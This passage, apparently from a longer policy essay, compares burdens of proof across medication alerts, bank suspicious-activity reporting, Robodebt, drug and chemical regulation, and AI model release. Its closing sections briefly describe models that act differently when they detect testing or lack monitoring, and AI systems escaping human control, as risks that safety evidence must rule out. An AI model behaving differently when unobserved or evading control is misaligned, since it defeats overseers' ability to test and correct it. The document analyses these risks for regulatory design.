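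Two hospitals in Riyadh required doctors to give a reason each time they dismissed a medication alert, and most of the responses explained nothing. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, counted 4.4 million alerts in two and a half years. On the wards, doctors got more than three alerts for every drug they ordered, and across both hospitals they dismissed 95% of alerts. In 38% of cases they chose the menu option for no reason, and in another 43% they chose "physician approved override", which only repeats that a physician had dismissed the alert. They typed something in fewer than 1% of cases, and 68% of those entries were strings such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

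Pharmacists who checked 307 of the Riyadh dismissals thought 79% were appropriate. For alerts about a newly recorded drug allergy, they approved of only 16 of 37 dismissals. These alerts were a tiny share of the total, while four out of five alerts warned about duplicate drugs. A doctor dismissing her fortieth duplicate warning of the day could easily dismiss an allergy warning in the same way.

Even a sensible reason for dismissing an alert is poor evidence of what the doctor did next. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied Boston practices that had already removed many pointless alerts. In 121 appropriate dismissals, doctors had chosen the reason "will monitor as recommended", but the patients' records showed monitoring in only 43. In another 80 dismissals, doctors had chosen "other" and left the text box empty, yet the records contained a possible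 reason in 70. A manager who read only the entries would have trusted many doctors whose patients' records showed no monitoring. The study covered the 62 prescribers who dismissed alerts most often, so other prescribers there may have been more conscientious.

The Boston software also put a heavier burden on the doctor when a drug combination was more dangerous. It blocked orders for life-threatening combinations until she dropped one of the drugs, required a reason for serious ones, and showed a notice that didn't interrupt her for milder ones. Doctors there dismissed 60% of the alerts that required a reason, but Boston and Riyadh differed in so many other ways that we can learn little about the design from the gap. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a recent review, found only single-site studies showing that hospitals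 can limit required reasons to the most severe alerts.

The chatbot company could similarly add a second automatic check before human review. If the check cleared 90% of the false flags and kept 95% of the true ones, reviewers would have about 1,090 flags to explain, which would take 36 hours instead of 336, but the company would miss about five more harms.

### Banks that report too much

American banks must file a suspicious activity report when they have reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves crimes such as money laundering. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. Regulators can fine a bank for failing to report, but nobody fines it for reporting an honest customer. The law also forbids the bank from telling the customer about the report, so he can't explain himself. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying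 Wolf”*, mentions Bob Dole, a former leader of the US Senate, as one such customer.

Takáts built a model of what these one-sided penalties do. A bank monitors a transfer and sees either a worrying sign or a reassuring one. Investigators learn only whether the bank filed a report, because a short form can't convey everything that its staff know about a customer. Let q be the probability of laundering given what the bank saw, d the chance that investigators uncover laundering that the bank didn't report, P the penalty and c the cost of filing. The bank files a report when:

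q × d × P > c

Suppose 1% of transfers are laundering and the sign is right 90% of the time. A transfer with a worrying sign then has an 8.3% chance of being laundering, and one with a reassuring sign about 0.11%. If filing a report costs $50 and investigators uncover a tenth of unreported laundering, the bank reports the worrying transfers once the penalty exceeds $6,000 (leaving aside the cost of monitoring). At a penalty of $100,000, it reports 10.8% of transfers, and investigators can focus on those. Once the penalty exceeds about $446,000, the bank also reports the reassuring transfers. A report then gives investigators no information, because every transfer has one and the chance that a reported transfer is laundering is still 1%.

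In Takáts's full model, where investigators also choose how hard to look, extreme penalties lead to no more prosecutions than no penalties at all, and banks still have to pay for the paperwork. Penalties should even fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because investigators then look harder, which already makes banks more afraid of missing something. Takáts also suggests charging banks a fee for each report, which the government could return to the industry as a whole, and giving banks that report well a period without fines.

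The evidence for the model is mixed. Takáts shows that American penalties and reports rose steeply around the turn of the century while prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999, but prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, but contrary to what the model would suggest, the increase wasn't limited to low-quality ones.

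Investigators seem to use reports mostly as an archive that they search once they have a name, a use that the model leaves out. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, and almost 64 million searches of the database that holds these and other filings. Only 11.7% of the criminal investigations opened by the US tax authority began with a filing from that database, but in 88.6% there was at least one filing about the main suspect. A needless report does less damage in an archive than in a queue, because nobody has to read it to reach the next one.

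Banks also had the burden of justifying a decision not to report. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), enforcement lawyers sometimes second-guessed such decisions unless the bank had documented them exhaustively. Analysts thus had to write up their decision either way, but risked a fine only when they cleared a customer.

On 9 October 2025, FinCEN (2025) and four other agencies told banks that they don't have to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). If they choose to, a short statement will usually do. The agencies added that the guidance changed no existing rule. FinCEN had only encouraged the practice, but banks had treated it as compulsory. Some will probably keep doing so. In Mondaq's *New FinCEN FAQs Clarify Certain SAR Filing Requirements*, a law firm still calls documentation prudent, which makes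 sense as long as regulators penalise only missed reports.

FinCEN (2026) proposed in April to limit the penalties. Once a bank had properly set up its anti-money-laundering programme, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious deficiencies in how the bank ran it. The Federal Reserve proposed in July to concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). If Takáts is right, a lower expected penalty will reduce needless reports more than shorter paperwork will.

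### Robodebt

A bank's report usually has no effect that the customer notices, but Australia's Robodebt scheme sent the flagged person a bill. From 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the yearly income in tax records with the earnings that benefit recipients had declared each fortnight. When the two didn't match, the department asked the person to explain. If she didn't answer or couldn't document her earnings, the system spread her yearly income evenly across the year and calculated how much benefit she should repay.

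Take a student who earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claimed benefits for the other half and correctly declared no income. Her yearly income of $13,000 averages $500 a fortnight. The calculation therefore showed $500 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits, and produced a debt she didn't owe. An expert who wrote a report for the later inquiry explained in Austaxpolicy that averaging assumes stable earnings all year, which students and many others without standard full-time jobs are unlikely to have.

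In legal terms, the department had created a rebuttable presumption of debt without producing any evidence that needed an answer. An honest student with a summer job causes the same mismatch as a dishonest one, so the average can't show what either student earned in a particular fortnight. Although people know best what they earned, few casual workers could easily prove it, because the scheme reached back to the financial year 2010–11 and few keep payslips that long. The department could have asked employers, so the rule that the burden falls on whoever can most easily produce the evidence supports the presumption less than it first appears to.

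The department could hardly detect the problem from the scheme's own records. Suppose the scheme flags 100 people, 40 of whom owe nothing, and half of those 40 can't find their payslips. If everyone who can't disprove a debt repays it, the department recovers money from the 60 people who owe it and 20 who don't. It may then conclude that 80% of its flags were right, when only 60% were.

Several oversight bodies looked into the scheme while it was running, and tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But each decision settled only one person's debt. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's banking regulator, notes that the scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government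 kept raising debts based on averages alone until November 2019.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that the department's use of averaging gave inaccurate results and broke the law on calculating income. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) quotes the commission's verdict that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" and traumatised people "on the off-chance they might owe money". The witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

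### Reasons for the person flagged

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, requires the organisation that acts on a flag to explain itself first. Under Article 17, a service that hosts users' content must send a user a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when it restricts her content or account because the content is illegal or breaks its terms. Restrictions include hiding or demoting a post as well as removing it. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the rule applied, whether software detected the content or made the decision, and how the user can challenge it. Services don't have to send a statement for deceptive commercial content posted in bulk.

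If Australia had applied such a rule, the department would have had to admit in each debt notice that it didn't know what the person had earned in the relevant fortnights and had divided her yearly income by 26. Many people would have seen at once what was wrong.

Under the Act, a removed post still stays down unless the user complains, so she has to act and answer the platform's reasons. Larger platforms must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months and may not let software alone decide them. A statement of reasons helps her more when it is detailed, and a platform that removes millions of posts will have software write most of its statements. If a statement names the rule but not the offending sentence, she has to guess which part of her post to defend.

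The Act also puts a burden on people who flag content. Someone who reports a post as illegal must explain why, and the service must tell her its decision. After a warning, platforms must suspend the handling of notices from people who frequently send clearly unfounded ones. American banks face no comparable penalty for reporting honest customers.

### Staff who raise the alarm

Employees at AI companies may notice a danger before any detector or regulator does. Their flags are rare and often rest on inside knowledge, so it is more worrying that employees will stay silent than that they will raise too many false flags. Unlike a program that flags an output, an engineer who reports a concern may lose her job.

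California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids companies that train the most advanced models from punishing employees for speaking up if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the general law protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. An engineer on another team who sees something dangerous but legal may therefore have no protection.

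According to the text on FindLaw, a covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" either that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

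Reasonable cause is a much lower standard than proof, and an employee can meet it and still be wrong. Suppose a tester finds that a model gave usable instructions for growing a pathogen in three out of 50 attempts, and her manager plans to release it anyway. She doesn't have to show that anybody would succeed with the instructions, but she does need results like these. A general feeling that the company is moving too fast wouldn't be enough. Strong evidence that a chatbot could drive 20 users to suicide in separate incidents wouldn't be enough either, unless the company had also broken the transparency rules. A breach of those rules is often easier to document. If the company's published plan promises a test that she knows nobody ran, she can point to the plan.

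This standard may keep people quiet if they can't tell how bad a danger would be. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at 100 deaths. AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Some Thoughts on SB 53* asked legislators to lower it and to protect anyone who reports in good faith, even if the risk turns out to be smaller. Legislators lowered the number to 50 but still required reasonable cause for protection against retaliation.

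The employee may take her concern to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. Journalists aren't on the list. If the company punishes her and she sues, she has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The burden then moves to the company, which must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway, for legitimate reasons.

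Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, where a good-faith belief is enough to report a concern. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the developer must give the person who reported the concern monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any the person has accused. A manager can still decide that a concern is unfounded, but can't let it lapse without anyone having to account for it.

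## What happened when makers of drugs and chemicals had to prove safety

An engineer who reports a danger at an AI company has to make a case against a product that her employer may already be selling. For three decades, American officials were in much the same position with medicines. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) recounts that a 1906 law let companies sell a medicine without first submitting anything to the government. An official who wanted it off the market had to prove that its label was false and, for claims about cures, that the seller intended to defraud people. A former shirt salesman sold an extract of horsetail weed as a treatment for diabetes. The government presented death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but the jury ruled for the salesman.

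Congress moved the burden of proof to drug manufacturers after 107 people died from a medicine containing a chemical relative of antifreeze. From 1938, manufacturers had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug was safe before they sold it. But the FDA had to find a good reason to reject the application within 60 days, or the drug could go on sale automatically.

This arrangement kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market, but only because Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, insisted that the testing was inadequate. In Western Europe, the drug caused thousands of birth defects. The 1938 law also left research almost unsupervised. Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that American doctors received over 2.5 million "experimental" thalidomide tablets and gave the drug to about 20,000 patients, and that ten deformed babies were born as a result.

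In 1962, Congress required manufacturers to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and barred them from selling it until the FDA explicitly approved it. If the FDA did nothing, the drug now stayed off the market. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for a new drug in 1958 and about 72,000 pages for an anaesthetic in 1968.

The new rule also covered drugs already on sale that the FDA had approved since 1938 for safety alone. The agency lets these drugs stay on the market until it finishes reviewing them, as FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* explains, so their makers have little reason to hurry. In 2003 Syntho, a manufacturer, asked for a hearing to defend two hormone tablets for menopausal symptoms. Lachman Consultants' *After 50 Years FDA Finalizes DESI Notice* (2026) reports that the FDA asked in 2011 and again in 2025 whether the company still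 wanted one. Syntho withdrew its request in August 2025, and in May 2026 the FDA ruled that such products lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness. Five similar proceedings are still open, more than 60 years after Congress put the burden of proof on manufacturers.

### Fewer new drugs

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known evaluation of the 1962 law. He counted an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs whose active ingredient nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He used the earlier relationship between new drugs and demand for medicine to estimate how many would have appeared without the law, and attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

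Peltzman also tried to determine whether patients had lost anything as a result. He reasoned that if doctors had been wasting money on useless drugs before 1962, sales of a typical new drug should have fallen over its first four years as doctors learned it didn't work. Sales barely fell. He estimated that having fewer useless drugs saved about $100 million a year, against losses of $300–400 million from missing drugs and information and another $50 million from weaker competition. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, he compared the net loss to a 5–10% tax on all prescriptions.

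Doctors may not be good enough at spotting useless drugs for this test to work. Seidman points out that they learn little from their own patients without large controlled experiments and rely heavily on what manufacturers tell them. The FDA's review of older drugs also makes the market before 1962 look worse. According to FDA Law Blog's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*, by 1984 the agency had found about 2,225 of some 3,400 products effective for at least one use, but had not found the other third effective for any. Peltzman's sources had put the share of ineffective drugs below 10%, but he looked only at new chemical entities, whereas the FDA's list included many combinations of old ingredients.

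Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, raised the more basic objection that Peltzman's method credits regulation with the effects of other changes. The thalidomide disaster could have made companies and doctors more cautious without any new law. Scientists had also developed more expensive safety tests, and the discoveries of the 1950s may have used up the easier opportunities.

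To separate these causes, Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, where drug companies had access to the same science and went through the same scare but had looser rules. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If American productivity would otherwise have followed Britain's, the 1962 law roughly doubled the cost of developing a new drug (estimates range from 1.8 to 2.3 times), which accounts for more than a third of the total increase in cost. Peltzman was therefore probably right that the law reduced the number of new drugs, but wrong to attribute the entire fall to it.

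At a Senate hearing in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson repeatedly challenged Peltzman to name one important drug that Americans were missing. Peltzman replied that his estimate included drugs that companies had never developed, which nobody could name. He did mention practolol, a heart drug that British doctors could prescribe, and it became the best-known example of a false stop. Practolol later turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and its maker withdrew it from general use, so the FDA had avoided at least some harm by keeping it off the American market.

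The FDA's critics still had a point about incentives. Alexander Schmidt, the agency's commissioner, said he could find no congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug, but that hearings criticising its approvals were too frequent to count. An official who expects such criticism has the same reason to refuse a drug as a Kentucky judge has to set money bail.

### A stricter test for milder diseases

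Companies usually have to design trials so that a drug with no effect has at most a 2.5% chance of passing, whether the disease is deadly or mild. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked what that chance should be if the FDA wanted to minimise harm to patients.

*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version, sets out the method. It rates the severity of a disease from 0 to 1, using deaths and years lived with disability. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The side effects of medical treatment score 0.07, which is used as the harm of giving a patient a useless drug. By this measure, rejecting a working drug for pancreatic cancer is about ten times as bad, per patient, as approving a useless one. For prostate cancer, rejecting a working drug is slightly less bad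 than approving a useless one. The calculation also counts the harm to people who take a useless drug during the trial, and to everyone who waits while the trial recruits more patients.

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Patients needed in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
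| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The 2019 version gives similar ranges, 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. The usual 2.5% is therefore far too strict for pancreatic cancer and about twice as lenient as it should be for prostate cancer. This calculation applies the threshold formula to whole trials, but unlike in the hospital example, the false stop is the more serious mistake when patients are dying.

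These figures assume that half of all drugs entering the trial work. Among 100 such drugs for pancreatic cancer, a standard trial that detects 90% of effective drugs would reject five good ones and approve about one useless drug. The looser test would reject fewer than one good drug and approve 14 useless ones. When each error is weighted by its harm per patient, the looser test does less than half as much harm after the trial as the standard one. But if only ten of the 100 drugs work, the looser test approves about 25 useless drugs alongside the ten good ones and does about twice as much harm as the standard test. A lenient standard could itself cause such a shift, because companies would have more reason to submit weak drugs. Regulators who want to relax the standard for a deadly disease therefore also need to watch whether companies start submitting weaker drugs.

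The FDA issued guidance in January 2026 on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with prior information. The first design approach the guidance lists is still to control the rate of false approvals, according to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog.

### When part of the proof comes later

Since 1992, the FDA has also been able to give people with serious illnesses earlier access to drugs through accelerated approval. The company shows an encouraging early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, and promises a further trial to confirm that patients live longer or feel better. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, applicants pay for research because they hope to win permission to sell. A company with accelerated approval already has that permission and could lose it if the further trial goes badly, so it has much less to gain from finishing the trial.

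*Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) examined drugs approved this way between 2012 and mid-2021. Companies typically had three and a half years to finish a trial. Of the 100 trials completed or due by September 2021, 54 were late. Twenty-four of those were still unfinished, typically 1.8 years after the deadline. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) reported in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* that four approvals had trials between five and almost 12 years late. Two public insurance programmes spent more than $18 billion in four years on drugs with overdue trials.

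*Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* gives a more favourable count. It classed as on time 22 of the 30 approvals that had been waiting more than 3.2 years for confirmation. Twelve of those were on time only because the FDA and the company had agreed on a new schedule. The other ten were keeping to their original deadlines.

A drug can stay on the market even after a confirmatory trial fails. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications*, which covers drugs for diseases other than cancer, identifies eight approved uses for which a confirmatory trial failed. Three later won regular approval because other trials succeeded. Only one lost its approval because of the failure, more than 11 years after the drug went on sale. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should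 be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025) reports on four cancer treatments that the FDA withdrew between one and 47 months after the bad results.

Congress responded in 2022 by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves the drug, as FDA Law Blog's *When is a Confirmatory Trial Underway or Conducted with Due Diligence Enough* (2025) explains. In the agency's own cancer data, drugs moved to regular approval after three years on average if the trial was already running and after 4.9 years if it started later, according to Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway*. Some of that gap may arise because companies start early when a trial looks easy. Dardouri and DiStefano, in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, still found 24 overdue trials in January 2026, but these were typically less than five months late. They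 counted somewhat differently from Deshmukh and colleagues, so the shorter delays can't be attributed entirely to the new rule.

### Chemicals that officials had to prove dangerous

Makers of industrial chemicals faced much weaker demands than drug companies. When Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, about 62,000 chemicals were already in use, and companies could keep selling them without submitting safety data. To restrict one, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to show that it posed an "unreasonable risk" and choose the "least burdensome" way to address that risk. The EPA could order a company to run tests, but it generally first needed evidence that the chemical might be dangerous or that many people were exposed to it, and often only the tests could supply that evidence.

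Companies had to notify the EPA before making a new chemical and could go ahead after 90 days if the agency didn't object, much as drug makers could before 1962. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that about 15% of these notices included any health or safety test data. The EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 older chemicals, and had restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals.

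Asbestos was one of the five. After ten years of work, the EPA decided in 1989 to ban almost all products containing it. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban. The judges accepted that asbestos can cause cancer, but objected that the EPA had compared a ban only with doing nothing and hadn't worked out what milder measures such as warning labels would achieve. They also found that it had paid too little attention to the dangers of substitutes.

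The EPA expected the ban to save between 148 and 202 lives for $450–800 million, or roughly $2–5 million per life. But the court looked at individual products. Banning asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save about seven lives over 13 years, at $30–40 million per life. The judges remarked that toothpicks would kill more than a dozen Americans in the same period. They read the law as requiring the EPA to show, for each product, that no less burdensome remedy would be enough, which is much harder than showing that asbestos kills people.

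The EPA didn't use this power to ban another existing chemical until Congress changed the law in 2016. Yet American asbestos consumption fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred by 2015. Lawsuits by sick workers probably achieved much of what the ban would have, although they came too late for the workers who sued. Few other chemicals cause a disease that is so easy to trace to its source.

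The 2016 reform dropped the "least burdensome" requirement. The EPA must now decide whether a chemical is dangerous without considering cost, which it may weigh only when it chooses a remedy. The agency must also make a finding on every new chemical before a company can sell it, so slow reviews now delay sales. The Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that the EPA had completed fewer than one in ten of these reviews within 90 days.

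In March 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported, and gave some factories up to 12 years to stop using it. Opponents challenged the rule in the same appeals court. In June 2025 the EPA asked the court for time to reconsider the ban, then dropped that plan a few weeks later.

### No data, no market

The European Union took the opposite approach in 2007 with REACH, a regulation whose name is short for Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals. Under its rule of "no data, no market", a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and submit safety information. Unlike the American law, REACH also applied this rule to chemicals already on the market. Companies had until 2010 to register those sold in the largest volumes and until 2018 to register the rest. By then they had registered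 more than 21,000 substances.

The European Commission predicted in 2003 that registration and testing would cost industry about €2.3 billion over 11 years. Companies spent an estimated €2.1 billion by the first deadline alone. The Commission also gave an illustrative figure of €50 billion over 30 years for the health benefits, which it reached by assuming how much disease the regulation would prevent.

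In 2018 the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) completed 286 detailed checks of companies' registration files and found important safety information missing in about three-quarters of them. ECHA tends to check files that look doubtful, so the overall share is probably lower. Companies left out studies, or relied without good grounds on results for a similar chemical. They could still sell the substance, because a file needs only to pass a completeness check to get a registration number, and ECHA had to examine just 5% of files in depth. In 2019 the EU decided to raise that minimum to 20%.

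Registration therefore imposes only a burden of production. A company has to submit information, but it doesn't have to persuade anyone that the chemical is safe before selling it. To restrict a chemical, the authorities must still show that it poses an unacceptable risk. In early 2023, five European countries proposed restricting more than 10,000 PFAS, or "forever chemicals", and ECHA's committees were still evaluating the proposal three years later.

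REACH does put the burden of persuasion on companies for a short list of especially hazardous substances, which they may use only with permission. If a company can't show that it adequately controls the risks, it has to prove that the benefits outweigh them and that no suitable alternative exists. The Commission gave a Canadian company permission to sell two lead-based pigments, even though competitors said they already had safer ones. Sweden sued, and in 2019 the EU's General Court annulled the permission. It held that if doubt remains about whether alternatives exist, the applicant hasn't met its burden. In the American asbestos case, the judges counted doubt about alternatives against the regulator.

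ECHA estimated in 2021 that the restrictions proposed over the previous five years would bring benefits of about €2.1 billion a year and cost €0.5 billion. These are forecasts from the restriction proposals, and nobody has measured how much illness REACH as a whole has prevented. REACH has given regulators more information than the 1976 American law did. But much of that information will remain unreliable unless someone checks it and can stop sales when a company doesn't correct its file.

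### Counting both kinds of mistakes

Two reports by the European Environment Agency, which advises the EU, describe hazards that governments recognised too late. They are both called *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001 and 2013). A British factory inspector warned about asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain banned the last common type of asbestos in 1999. The first report cites a Dutch estimate that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands 34,000 victims and €19 billion in costs.

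These histories can't show how often early warnings are right, because the agency chose cases in which they were. For the second report, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner therefore examined 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms. They judged that only four were: saccharin, food irradiation, a maize disease, and the swine flu that led the American government to vaccinate more than 40 million people in 1976. In many of the other cases the risk was real or scientists hadn't settled the question, and in some no regulator had acted on the alarm.

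Hansen and Tickner's study doesn't show that 95% of warnings are justified, because it started from a list of complaints and so couldn't include false alarms that nobody complained about. Once a government restricts a substance, companies also have less reason to pay for research that might clear it. And the list could hardly include the drugs Peltzman worried about, because nobody raises an alarm about a medicine that a company abandons in the laboratory.

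Studies of delay have found large costs. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, the economist Casey Mulligan estimated that waiting half a year for Covid-19 vaccines cost the United States about a trillion dollars, even though the FDA had sped up its procedures. The pandemic had shut down much of the economy, so his estimate doesn't suggest that delays to ordinary drugs are nearly as expensive.

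*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Tomas Philipson and colleagues, 2005) compares the years of life saved by faster drug approval with the years lost to unsafe drugs. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide faster. The paper estimates that earlier access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Even on pessimistic assumptions, drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn for safety reasons accounted for no more than about 56,000 lost years. Companies had to prove as much as before, so the gain came from shorter waits. A regulator that wants to wrongly hold up fewer products can therefore try hiring more staff before it lowers the standard of proof.

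### Where AI differs from a pill

A pill has the same ingredients five years after its trial, but a software company may change an AI model every month. If the vendor of the hospital's triage model had three and a half years to complete a confirmatory trial, as drug companies typically do, it could release 42 versions at that rate, and the trial would have tested a model that no hospital still used. The hospital could freeze the model during the trial, but patients would then miss improvements, including fixes for dangerous errors. It could instead run a short test on every version, but that might miss rare harms. But the vendor can replace a faulty version overnight, whereas asbestos stays in the walls. That weakens the case for demanding full proof in advance, unless the developer has published the model for anyone to download and can't take it back.

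Drug regulators also have better tests. Doctors broadly agree that a cancer drug should help patients live longer or feel better, and a hospital can check whether its triage model ranks septic patients as urgent. Developers and their critics often disagree about what a general-purpose chatbot must do to count as safe, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. A rule that only 2.5% of harmful models may pass is of little use when people disagree about what counts as passing. As with REACH, a developer could then meet its burden by submitting results from many tests that it chose itself.

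Still, good tests may be lacking partly because no one has required them. Controlled trials were still developing before 1962, and Meadows quotes an FDA official who credits the agency's enforcement of the law with helping to make them standard. AI researchers may agree on tests sooner if regulators start by requiring imperfect ones than if regulators wait for agreement.

Isakov and colleagues also assume in their calculations that the same patients bear the harm from both mistakes. Someone with pancreatic cancer may reasonably accept a 28% chance that a useless drug passes its trial, because she is the one who will die if the FDA rejects a good drug. But AI models can harm people who never chose to use them. If a model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, the patients gain nothing from his access to it. Chemical regulation is the better precedent for such risks, since the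 mechanic who breathed asbestos dust from other people's brakes hadn't chosen to buy them. Users' willingness to take a risk is a good reason to relax the standard of proof only to the extent that the risk is theirs.

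## Releasing a model

In 2023 a few small groups outside the AI companies began testing new language models before their release for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful advice on biological weapons. Some people in the field concluded that a company could release a model as long as these evaluators found no problems. Others objected, in a debate on an online forum, that this wrongly put the burden on the evaluators, because everybody would treat a model as safe if the evaluators ran out of time or ideas. The objectors wanted developers to present evidence of safety to a government body, much as drug companies have to.

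Failing to find a danger is weak evidence of safety when the search was short. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous and evaluators would notice the danger 30% of the time. If they find nothing, the probability that the model is dangerous falls from 10% to about 7%. If they would notice the danger 95% of the time, it falls to about 0.6%. The developer largely determines which case is closer to the truth, because it decides how long the evaluators get and which version of the model they see.

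### Affirmative safety

In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose that a regulator list the disasters it worries about and set a maximum probability for each. A developer would then have to show that its work stays below every limit. Their example limits are 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons or for AI systems that escape human control, 1 in 10,000 for a widespread rise in discrimination, and 1 in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock. They borrow the approach from industries such as nuclear power, where American reactor designers have to show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

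A developer could offer evidence about what the model does, how it works inside, or how engineers built it. To test what the model does, the developer might train it on feedback from a novice, then ask an expert whether it has learned the task or only how to give answers the novice likes. To test whether the developer understands how models work inside, a regulator could provide 100 models that behave identically in tests, some of which would ignore instructions if they detected no monitoring. The developer would have to identify those models with tools that read their internal activity. Evidence about how engineers built the model might include mathematical proofs that the training process or the hardware has certain safe properties. Wasil and colleagues would also count protection against theft, a good safety culture and emergency plans as evidence.

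Critics in the 2023 debate replied that nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like, so a rule that required one before release would block every release and effectively ban AI development. Much of the evidence from that period supports them. Wasil and colleagues concede that attackers could easily get around the safeguards of current models, and that research on model internals had not yet produced anything that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) judged the methods for assessing risk too immature for good quantitative analysis.

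Some critics expected regulators to avoid a ban by accepting something else, perhaps a 6,000-page filing that only companies with large compliance departments could produce, or a proof of something narrow, such as that a model never uses a racial slur. Neither would do much to prevent a catastrophe.

The usual reply to the objection that nobody can prove a model is perfectly safe is that developers only need to give evidence that the risk is below a set level. Countries license nuclear reactors even though nobody can prove that a reactor will never melt down. This answers the objection taken literally, but in practice a lot depends on what the level is and how anyone would estimate the risk.

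A developer that runs many independent tests without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about three divided by the number of tests. Supporting a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tests without a failure. These tests measure the rate of bad answers, so to estimate the risk of a disaster, the developer also has to estimate how many people would try to build a weapon with the model's help and how often that help would turn a failed attempt into a successful one. If ten people a year try, the model helps one in 100 of them, and one in 1,000 of those it helps succeeds because of it, the risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, which is ten times a yearly limit of 1 in 100,000. The developer can measure how often the model helps and can reduce it with better safeguards. The other two numbers are mostly guesses, and if the regulator guesses that one person a year would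 try rather than ten, the same model just meets the limit.

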